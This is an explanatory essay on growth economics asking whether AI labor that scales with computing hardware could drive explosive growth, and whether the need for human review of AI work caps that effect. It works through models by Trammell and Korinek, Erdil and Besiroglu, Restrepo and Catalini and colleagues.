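# Why explosive-growth arguments depend on AI labor that scales with compute

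## How growth models treat labor, machines and ideas

World output grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that sufficiently capable AI could cause explosive growth, raising that rate to around 30% or more. The world economy would then double in less than three years instead of 23. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold at 30% annual growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same figure but require output to be 30% above its previous peak, which excludes quick recoveries from disasters.

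The argument that AI could cause explosive growth depends on AI replacing workers. Being useful is not enough, since US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through the spread of both electricity and the computer. An economy can build more machines whenever it has output to spare, but it cannot build more workers, and in standard growth models this shortage of workers holds growth down. If AI could do a worker's job, and firms could add more of it by buying more computer chips, the shortage would disappear. The main objection is that skilled people have to check AI work before anyone can rely on it, and the supply of skilled people does not grow with the supply of chips. Both the argument and the objection use concepts from growth theory, most of which can be expressed in two equations.

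### Machines and workers

Growth models start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from what it has. A common form is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor, and A is technology, meaning how much the economy gets out of given machines and workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures the weight of capital. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive this formula by treating production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In their version, α reflects the share and importance of the tasks machines have taken over.

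Suppose α is 0.4 and the number of workers stays fixed. Doubling the machines then multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. An economy with 100 machines and an output of 100 gets 32 more units from its next 100 machines. The 200 machines after that add 42 units, or 21 per hundred, and the 400 after those add only 14 per hundred. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it happens because the same workers are spread across more and more machines. Machines also wear out. An economy that saves a fixed share of its output therefore eventually uses all its new machines to replace old ones, and growth stops unless the workforce grows or technology improves.

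Doubling machines and workers together doubles output exactly, because 2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2. The usual justification is a replication argument, which holds that an identical factory on identical land, staffed with equally good workers, will produce as much as the first. But the second factory needs a second set of workers, who are hard to find. Growth theorists call an input an accumulable factor if the economy can make more of it by investing its output. Machines are accumulable, but workers in a modern economy are not, since a rich country that invests more does not get more people. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that because capital accumulates with output and labor does not, labor, the scarcer input, holds output back. Sustained growth since the Industrial Revolution has therefore needed technology that makes each worker more productive.

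Robert Solow's models of the 1950s, which became the standard ones, do not explain where technology comes from. They assume that labor and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that this amounts to building in constant growth from the start.

### Ideas

Later theorists, above all Paul Romer, tried to explain technology by asking what kind of thing an idea is. A machine serves one user at a time, but any number of people can use an idea at once, so economists call ideas nonrival. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of office computing. A million workers need a million computers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once.

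By the replication argument, doubling machines and workers doubles output, even without new ideas. Because ideas are nonrival, doubling technology as well quadruples output. Roodman's example economy starts with one unit of every input and an output of 1. In the first generation it invests enough to double every input, including technology, and output rises to 4. It now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it can triple every input, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because higher output allows more investment in every input, including technology.

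How fast technology improves depends on who is working on it and on how much they have already found. Jones writes this as an ideas equation, which in slightly different notation is

dA/dt ∝ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. L now stands for the number of people doing research, which the simplest version treats as a fixed share of the workforce. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ/A^β. A constant number of researchers would therefore deliver the same percentage growth forever if β were zero, but when β is above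 zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances unless the number of researchers increases.

β appears to be well above zero for the US economy as a whole. Jones estimates it at about 3, assuming λ is 1. At that value, each time technology doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth takes eight times as many researchers. For computer chips, β is much lower, at about 0.2. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years between 1971 and 2010, though by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s.

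The ratio λ/β gives what economists call the returns to research, the percentage gain in a technology from a 1% rise in the cumulative research effort behind it. Jones's figures imply returns of about a third of a percent for the US economy (Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32) and about 5% for chip density. These returns differ so much that an estimate from one field is a poor guide to another.

In the ideas equation, technology eventually grows at a rate of λn/β if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, and its growth fades toward zero if that number stops growing. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from longer schooling, less misallocation of resources and a rising share of people in research, and none of these trends can continue forever. The theory therefore predicts a slowdown unless something replaces the missing researchers,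 and it allows explosive growth if AI can do research.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate, so the doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. The table compares two economies that both start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2% a year. The rate stays at 2% in one and rises in proportion to output in the other.

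| Year | Output, exponential | Output, hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 182 | 250 | 5% |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 10% |
| 45 | 246 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 272 | infinite | infinite |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first ten years. The hyperbolic economy passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth only in its 47th year, about three years before the end. Explosive growth also doesn't have to be hyperbolic, since an economy growing at a steady 30% a year would be growing explosively but exponentially.

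Nobody expects infinite output. Solow pointed out that saying a quantity will pass every bound by a given date is a much stronger claim than saying it will do so eventually. Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equations become inaccurate at some point as output rises, when factors they leave out, such as the time needed to adopt inventions or the depletion of natural resources, start to matter. An economy could still grow a great deal before reaching that point.

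### The population loop and how it broke

Hyperbolic growth needs a loop in which output feeds the inputs that produce it. For most of history, more output may have fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until the available technology can feed no more with the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. A population twice as large then produces twice as many inventions, so technology grows twice as fast, and so does the population that lives off it.

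Kremer's figures roughly fit this reasoning. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1500 there were 425 million people, growing at 0.25%, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing at 2%. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not borrow each other's inventions. Those that began with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

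The loop broke when, from about 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth likewise declines once incomes are high enough.

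A 1960 population forecast shows how a hyperbolic curve goes wrong when the feedback loop behind it fails. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Rocha (2026), who discussed the work with von Foerster, describes the forecast as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* and says that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene.

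Scholars dispute whether growth accelerated over the long run. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to world output since 10,000 BC and got a median explosion date of 2047, but growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model could comfortably explain, and has been slower since 1990. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population grew exponentially at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Growth may instead have stepped up just once, around the Industrial Revolution, and the ancient figures are too rough to rule that out. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the data are debatable, but they find the case for AI-driven growth persuasive even if the population loop explains the past poorly. Their logic seems right, since the production function and the ideas equation also describe modern economies, but the case would then depend more on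 theory.

### Substitutes and weak links

Whether AI could restart the loop depends partly on how well it can substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which cost-conscious buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and oil have a high elasticity because a restaurant that runs short of butter can cook with oil and lose very little. Cooks and ovens have a low elasticity because, if the restaurant runs short of cooks, a second oven may help a bit but a tenth will not help at all.

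The production function above has an elasticity of one, so extra machines always raise output, but by less and less. With α at 0.4, a fixed workforce needs nearly six times as many machines to double its output. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the machines in the same economy raises output by 25% instead of 32%, and even an unlimited number of machines cannot raise it by more than 67%. If the elasticity is above one, machines can keep output growing without more workers. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labor today is no higher than one.

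A low elasticity often comes from a weak link, an essential task that holds back total output if progress on it is slow. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares this to an assembly line where each worker knows only one job. The line moves at the speed of the slowest worker, however fast the others become. Weak-link models treat an entire economy or research process as a set of such tasks.

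### Two ways for AI to work

Where AI belongs in the production function depends on what it can do. AI that serves as a better tool raises K or A, and growth continues much as it did after electricity, but AI that can do a person's job adds to L. Economists call the combined contribution of human and AI work to production or research effective labor, and AI's part of it can grow as fast as people are willing to pay for it. Besiroglu points out that digital workers are computations on chips, so spending more on AI hardware produces more of them.

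That picture assumes compute-scaled AI labor, which is AI work whose usable quantity rises in step with the computing hardware that runs it, with no matching rise in human hours. Twice as many chips will produce about twice as many computer programs or draft proofs, but a draft adds nothing to output if nobody will rely on it. Much AI work may instead be checked assistance, which counts as output only after a skilled person has reviewed it. The review burden is the number of human review hours needed for each unit of AI work released for use. Suppose a firm's engineers can spare 3,000 hours a week for review and each unit takes half an hour. The firm can release 6,000 units a week, and doubling its chips would increase the number of drafts awaiting review without increasing the number released.

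Greater ability does not determine which kind of labor an AI system supplies. Ability is often measured by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model with a one-day time horizon still fails half of the day-long tasks it is tested on, so a person or another system has to check which ones it got right. Better models may need less checking per unit of work, and software may take over some of the checking that people do now. If the amount of review fell steadily but never reached zero, it is unclear whether checked assistance could still produce the feedback loop that ended when families began having fewer children, or whether the people doing the checking would limit it.

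## The case that growth explodes only when labor can be built like capital

The population loop broke because extra output stopped producing extra people. Many who expect explosive growth think AI systems could replace the missing people. If an economy could build workers as it builds factories, little in the standard models would keep growth near 3%.

### Why returns to investment stop falling

The argument starts from the production function Y = A K^α L^(1−α) and changes one thing. In a model by Trammell and Korinek, the economy can use its capital in two ways. Part of it, K_E, is ordinary equipment that needs a worker. The rest, K_AI, is hardware that runs AI workers, and each unit of it does the work of c people. AI work adds directly to human work, so output is

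Y = A K_E^α (L + cK_AI)^(1−α)

Firms divide their capital so that another unit earns the same in either use. Solving for that division gives equipment of (α/c)(L + cK) and effective labor of (1−α)(L + cK), where K is all the capital together. Both are fixed proportions of L + cK. When that total doubles, equipment and effective labor both double, and so does output:

Y = A B (L + cK)

The constant B depends only on α and c. The exponent on capital has gone, and with it the diminishing returns.

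The table continues the earlier example of an economy with 100 machines and an output of 100. It assumes 100 human workers and an α of 0.4, with each unit of AI hardware doing the work of one person. "Machines" includes both equipment and AI hardware.

| Machines | Output, people only | AI workers | Output with AI workers | Output if only 80 AI workers are usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 102 | 102 |
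| 200 | 132 | 80 | 153 | 153 |
| 400 | 174 | 200 | 255 | 227 |
| 800 | 230 | 440 | 459 | 313 |

When all the workers are people, each extra hundred machines adds less than the previous hundred, but with AI workers each extra hundred always adds 51 units because the economy can build operators along with the machines.

Investment can then keep the economy growing without new technology. Suppose that a unit of output buys one machine, that the economy saves 20% of its output and that 5% of machines wear out each year. Once people contribute only a small part of the total, every 100 machines produce 51 units of output. The economy saves about 10 of these and needs 5 to replace worn-out machines, so it grows by about 5% a year as long as it keeps saving. If it saved 40%, it would grow by about 15%. Growth also depends on the cost of AI workers. If each unit of hardware did the work of ten people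 instead of one, output per machine would roughly quadruple, and an economy that saved 20% would grow by about 36% a year.

### Why growth then accelerates

The argument so far has held technology, A, fixed. Since A multiplies everything else in the formula, better technology raises each machine's output and therefore the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with robots that double in number one year and triple the next. If technology improves at a steady rate, the economy's growth rate rises exponentially, though output never becomes infinite at a finite date. This acceleration can be slow, since with technology improving by 1.5% a year, the growth rate takes about 47 years to double.

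AI workers can also do research, which speeds up growth further through the ideas equation. If a fixed share of them does research, the number of researchers grows in proportion to hardware. Jones estimates that in the US economy, technology doubles each time research effort rises about eightfold. A country with a stable population can keep multiplying its research effort like that by building more chips, which it could not do with human researchers alone.

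Suppose that hardware doubles every four years and, for simplicity, never wears out. An eightfold increase then takes 12 years. By then technology has doubled, so each machine produces twice as much and hardware doubles every two years. The next eightfold increase takes six years, the one after that three, and the next 18 months. These intervals never add up to more than 24 years, however many there are, so growth is hyperbolic. If ideas were harder to find, this would be delayed but not prevented. For example, if each doubling of technology took 64 times the research effort, the intervals would add up to 48 years.

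Davidson describes this as the old population loop with AI systems in place of people. Davidson also used several growth models to test the objection that the old loop may have ended because research ran into steeper diminishing returns in the twentieth century. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating despite these diminishing returns if population had continued to rise with output. The fall in birth rates would also have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. This suggests that labor is the missing part of the loop, though the models can't rule out other explanations.

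Even the people who make this argument are cautious about it. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI robots could do every human job more cheaply. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

### The step that fails if people must check the work

The derivation depends on writing effective labor as L + cK_AI, where c stays constant however much hardware there is. This formula represents AI labor that scales with compute, and it does not fit AI assistance that people check.

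The last column of the table shows an economy where reviewers can keep up with 80 AI workers and the remaining machines are used as equipment. Each extra hundred machines adds 37 units of output between 200 and 400 machines, but only 22 between 400 and 800. Returns diminish again, so saving alone can no longer sustain growth. Research also slows, because the number of useful AI researchers again depends on the number of people. The other steps of the argument are still mathematically valid, but they no longer describe this economy.

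### When AI workers become worth building

Economists worked out much of this argument long before today's AI systems existed. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, modeled an economy in which computers are at first expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage over people. At that stage they complement human workers, and wages rise as computers improve. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and wages can then fall. Growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, close to the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Technology in general improves at a fixed rate in the model, so the jump does not depend on machines doing research.

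The same logic determines when firms would start to build AI workers. In Trammell and Korinek's version, firms buy only equipment until capital per person passes α/((1−α)c). Beyond that point, labor is so scarce relative to equipment that another AI worker earns more than another machine. An economy can reach this threshold because AI gets cheaper or more capable, which raises c, or because ordinary growth makes human labor more expensive while c stays the same. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at any finite cost, firms will eventually find it profitable to build them.

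Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to reach 30% a year, assuming that technology never improves and that doubling workers and capital only doubles output. With US figures for the capital stock and the workforce, the condition is

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the cost from the computing power of the human brain, which the researcher Joseph Carlsmith put at around 10^15 operations a second. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 at the prices they used. At that cost the economy would have to save 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country. The result would be explosive growth that is exponential and not hyperbolic, and it would come entirely from the expanding workforce.

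This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Carlsmith's range also includes 10^16 operations a second, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and require the economy to save everything it produces. If hardware lost 30% of its value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. The calculation leaves out robot bodies and the effect of surging demand on chip prices.

Falling prices have the opposite effect. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance, measured on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Their September 2026 report is part of *Economic impact of AI*, a collection by the research organization Epoch AI. Lower costs let a given budget run more AI workers, but they don't measure how much of the work is usable without review.

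### Which work AI would have to do

Trammell and Korinek show that growth can continue even if AI is an imperfect substitute for people. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above one, output per machine levels off above zero as machines accumulate, so an economy that saves enough can keep growing.

Which jobs AI can take over matters more. Suppose AI did all research while production still needed people. Trammell and Korinek find that, with returns to research of about a third, this would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Progress could be faster for a while as spending on AI research surged, and that might help automate production sooner.

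Automating the production of machines and chips would do more, because capital could then multiply without human labor, even if people were still essential for making consumer goods. If α were 0.4 in the consumer sector, 75% annual growth in machines would raise consumption by 30% a year. Consumption would grow this fast only if the elasticity in that sector were at least one, since otherwise the need for human labor would still limit it.

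*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result without choosing a particular production function. The paper divides work into bottleneck tasks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which need not. Restrepo suggests energy production and logistics as examples of bottlenecks, and hospitality and crafts as possible supplementary work. The central premise is that AI can do every task with a finite amount of computation and no human input or guidance.

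If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay fixed while computing power expanded everything else. The task would become steadily more valuable, until it was worth using computing power on it despite the expense. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated. If every task is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, and H is human work measured by the computing power needed to replace it. The formula has the same linear form as L + cK, and it holds for any production function in which doubling all the inputs doubles output. Any supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds a limited amount to the total.

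Output in Restrepo's model eventually grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. If β is 3, 30% annual growth in computing power would bring 40% annual economic growth. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, because that would take an explosion in computing power.

This result differs from Trammell and Korinek's because the two models treat chips differently. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If the economy instead buys chips out of its output, faster growth funds faster chip production, and growth accelerates. Both results depend on AI labor that scales with computing power, and hyperbolic growth also requires computing power that scales with output.

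### Counting digital workers

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on c. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task with a simple ratio:

digital workers = computing power assigned to the task ÷ computing power needed to match one person

If matching one person takes 10^15 operations a second, a data center that assigns 10^21 operations a second to the task has a million digital workers, and doubling its chips gives it two million.

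In *GATE*, the computing power needed per digital worker rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. It rises further if developers have not yet trained a model large enough to do the task efficiently. If the model is far too small, no amount of computing power used to run it makes the task possible. Developers can therefore use extra chips either to train larger models that can do more kinds of work or to run more digital workers on tasks that AI can already do. Neither the available computing power nor the amount needed per worker includes human time, so GATE's digital workers are compute-scaled AI labor by definition.

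Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, applied this kind of reasoning to a real company. They first estimated how many tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating each day. They did this in two ways:

- **From hardware.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that comes to between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
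- **From usage.** ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. With an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, and a further quarter for business customers, the total is about 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work was harder. The table shows the two conversions used and an older method based on the brain.

| Basis of comparison | One person's working day | Digital workers |
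|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (380 words a minute) | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of the brain | 10^15 operations a second | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI used the first two rows to estimate a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is at best a rough indication of scale.

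The figure also covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. Epoch AI says that even if AI could do every job, 7 million workers would be too few to cause explosive growth, because the world's workforce is about a hundred times larger or more. They would still be a very large addition to AI research, since the leading AI companies together employed only around 10,000 people. The calculation also does not subtract work that a person would reject, or count the hours spent finding it. It measures how much AI work the chips could produce, which is an upper limit on how much anyone could use.

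Computing power has grown since then. The 2025 estimate put OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI has since estimated that the world has around 20 million, and that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the global supply at the end of 2025.

A newer estimate by Jason Li, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, covers the whole industry. Li estimated that the high-speed memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. Epoch AI points out that the upper end of the range would mean more AI agents than US workers. But an agent is a running copy of a model and not necessarily equivalent to one worker, so Li's range is not directly comparable with the earlier 7 million.

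### Copying a trained model

Another advantage of AI workers over human ones is that developers can copy them. Each person has to learn a profession separately, but a company can train a model once and run it many times, spreading the cost of training over all the copies. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a company can pick its best system and copy only that one. This could matter a lot in research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that returns to research would be about three fifths, instead of one third, if the average ability of researchers did not fall as more people entered the field.

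Copying could even produce hyperbolic growth without any new ideas. Epoch AI makes this argument with two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles its output, and a developer who spends more on training can spend less on running the model for the same result. Together they imply that

output ∝ I × T^γ

where I is the computing power used to run the model, T is the computing power used to train it, and γ measures how well one substitutes for the other. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that γ is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. An economy that doubled both kinds of computing power would then get four times the output. Half of that gain would come from running more copies and half from running better-trained ones. If the output consisted of more chips, each doubling of the chip stock would lead to faster chip production, and growth would be hyperbolic.

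The trade-off between training and running a model typically holds over only a few orders of magnitude. For any given task, more training will also probably stop bringing meaningful improvement at some point. Epoch AI therefore expects increasing returns to last for some number of doublings and then stop. The assumption that twice as many copies produce twice as much output matters more here, because it is the L + cK assumption again.

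### The knife-edge objection

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects that the models of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth only because of a very precise assumption. Suppose that, after full automation, output is proportional to K^r, where K is capital. If r is exactly 1, investment can sustain steady growth forever. If r is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call r = 1 a knife-edge condition, and there is no obvious reason why the real economy should meet it.

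The objection is correct about the very long run, but diminishing returns could take a long time to have much effect. Suppose r is 0.95 because land and other natural resources, which nobody can build more of, account for 5% of production. If technology is fixed and capital doesn't wear out, the growth rate is proportional to K^(−0.05), so the capital stock would have to grow about a millionfold before the growth rate halved. Trammell and Korinek show that with steady improvements in technology, growth would settle at a rate of g/(1−r), where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improved by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year with r at 0.95, compared with 1.5% with r at a third, roughly its value today.

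If AI also does research, r can be much lower. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic whenever

r + λ/β > 1

With returns to research (λ/β) of 0.32, any r above 0.68 is enough for explosive growth. At 0.68, doubling every machine and every AI worker would raise output by only 60%, well short of the doubling that the replication argument implies. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek have since extended the condition to cover research on both hardware and software.

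Davidson also applies the objection to steady exponential growth, which usually requires a precise assumption. The economist Jakub Growiec has proved this for a wide class of growth models. The theory Davidson finds most plausible attributes steady growth to exponential population growth, which the United Nations does not expect to continue. So a forecast of 2% growth for the next century is also open to the knife-edge objection.

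The Foundation for American Innovation anticipates part of this reply. It expects returns to research to fall from 0.32 toward zero unless there is a major breakthrough. It also argues that gains in one industry do not add up to gains for the whole economy. A pizzeria might get more efficient the more it sells, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with hamburgers. In some growth models, new products absorb research effort in this way and keep technology growing at a constant rate. Even then, automated production would make growth accelerate if r were close to 1, because each improvement in technology would raise the output of every machine.

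The foundation also questions whether anyone would buy so much output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a related worry, that giving each person more may be harder than supplying more people. They reply that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude and require no new technology, provided there were enough resources.

The objection is strongest if research stops improving technology and r is also well below 1. With r at 0.68 and no technological progress, growth would halve each time the capital stock grew about ninefold, and a boom could fade within a few doublings. How far r falls short of 1 depends mostly on land, energy and other physical limits, which economists can try to measure. An economy could grow explosively for decades with r somewhat below 1, but only if the usable output of its AI workers rises with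 the amount of hardware.

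## The case that human checking caps what AI labor can add

In the formula L + cK_AI, every new unit of hardware adds as much usable work as the one before. If people have to approve AI work before anyone relies on it, this holds only until the reviewers have no time to check more.

### A cap set by review hours

Let R be the number of hours that reviewers can work in a year, and let b be the review burden, measured here in hours of review for each hour of AI work. Usable AI work is then the smaller of what the hardware can produce and what the reviewers can approve:

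usable AI work = min(cK_AI, R/b)

Suppose a million people review AI work full time, 2,000 hours a year each, and take six minutes to check each hour of it, so b is 0.1. In their 2 billion hours, they can check and release 20 billion hours of AI work, or 10 million worker-years. If the hardware can produce only 5 million worker-years, half of the reviewers' time goes unused, and more chips would increase the amount of work released. If it can produce 100 million, 90 million go unchecked, and more chips would not increase the amount released.

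Once the reviewers are the limit, growth in hardware drops out of the calculation:

growth in usable AI work = growth in review hours + rate at which the review burden falls

If total review hours grow by 1% a year and the hours needed to review each unit of AI work fall by 5%, usable AI work grows by about 6% a year, whether the stock of chips grows by 10% or by 100%. If the hours needed per unit stay constant, usable AI work can grow only as fast as the number of reviewers, and the economy again depends on its supply of people.

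The burden of checking depends partly on how firms organize work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that people do themselves, do with help from AI, or leave to AI in unbroken chains. If a person checks only the end of a chain, one review covers all its steps, so longer chains mean less review per step.

Even if the review burden stays constant, AI can add a lot. Each reviewer in the example releases ten times as much work as one person could do, so the cap limits continued growth but could still be far above today's output. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of zero between AI work and human review, meaning that no amount of extra AI work can make up for a shortage of review. This is an extreme case, and in practice extra AI work may partly make up for a shortage.

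### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Economists have long used a similar formula for managers and experts inside firms. *The Turing Valley* (2024) describes the standard model, in which a helper who spends a fraction c of their time on each problem that others pass up can handle 1/c problems. If c is 0.1, one helper can handle ten problems.

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this kind of model. Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Every job involves a problem of unknown difficulty, and a person with a z of 0.6 can solve 60% of them. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", which takes up a fraction h of the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

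number of workers = 1 / (h(1 − z))

where z is the workers' knowledge. If h is 0.5, a solver can support between three and four workers who solve 42.5% of their problems, or about 13 who solve 85%.

Each AI agent in the model uses one unit of computing power, and all agents have the same fixed knowledge. Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous and non-autonomous AI. Autonomous AI can take on jobs by itself, ask people for help or give help to people. Non-autonomous AI can only advise a person who is doing a job. In both cases they assume there is more computing power than people can work with.

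Total output is higher with autonomous AI because agents without a human partner can work alone. If they solve 85% of their problems, another 100 units of computing power add 85 units of output. Non-autonomous agents without a human partner have nothing to do, so extra computing power adds nothing and its rental price falls to zero. The least knowledgeable people benefit more from non-autonomous AI, however, so a rule that kept people involved could reduce inequality while lowering output.

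This contrast is the same as the one between compute-scaled labor and AI work that needs human time, but the model may make autonomy look easier than it is. Its workers, including the AI agents, can tell when they have failed and ask for help only then, so one person can support more agents as the agents improve. If an agent can't tell its failures from its successes, someone has to check all of its work. An agent's failures also do no harm in the model, since a failed job produces nothing.

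The model is static, so it cannot show how fast an economy would grow. It holds computing power and the AI's knowledge fixed, and it has no saving, investment or research. But the zero rental price suggests that if AI could only advise, people might stop investing in more chips, because the chips would earn nothing until AI became more autonomous or people found more uses for its advice.

### Human time as the fixed budget

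Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put human checking into a growth model. They start from a fixed budget of human time, which they set to 1:

1 = T_m + T_v + T_e + T_s

In slightly simplified notation, T_m is time spent on measurable work, which AI can learn to do because data can capture the results. T_v is time spent steering and checking work where no reliable measure exists. T_e is time spent in formal education, and T_s is time spent practicing in order to learn. Checking counts toward T_v only if it still needs human judgment, so automated software tests don't count.

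Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) also expect human judgment to matter. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, they treat AI as a tool that replaces skill in carrying out work and may complement its user's judgment. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to acquire much of that judgment too. They think human time will remain scarce, because someone who can judge one AI agent's work cannot judge the work of a hundred at once.

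Their model compares two costs for each task. In its simplest version, i ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and the costs are

cost to automate = i / K_C

cost to check = w × t / S

K_C is computing power, adjusted for the knowledge that AI can draw on, and w is the wage. S is the reviewer's stock of experience, and t is the time it takes for a task's true result to become known. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Reading the investment proposal might take an afternoon, but whoever approves it is responsible for the outcome until the result is known, and Catalini and colleagues count that responsibility as part of the cost of checking. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

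Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than paying a worker. They can afford to check it if checking costs less than a budget, B, which depends on how much a mistake would cost them. The verifiable share, s, is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. More computing power makes automation cheaper but leaves the cost of checking unchanged, so AI takes over more tasks that firms can't afford to check.

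Output depends on technology, capital and effective labor in the usual way. Effective labor, E, is

E = V^(1−m) × M^m

V = S × T_v

M = T_m + s × L_AI

V is the economy's capacity to steer and check work, which depends on the hours people spend on it and their experience. M is measurable work, done by people or by AI whose results people can check. L_AI is total AI labor, which grows in proportion to computing power, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight of measurable work.

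Unchecked AI work adds nothing to E and can also do damage. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes all its tests but contains a security flaw. The model subtracts (1 − τ)(1 − s)L_AI from the resources available for consumption and investment, where τ measures how closely AI does what people intend. Since AI labor grows in proportion to capital, this loss acts like faster depreciation, using up a constant fraction of the capital stock each year as long as s and τ stay the same.

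### Whether the cap is strict

Catalini and colleagues write in their introduction that economic value "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their equations do not imply this. Their formula for effective labor has an elasticity of substitution of one between checking capacity and measurable work, so more checked AI work always raises effective labor, even if checking capacity never grows.

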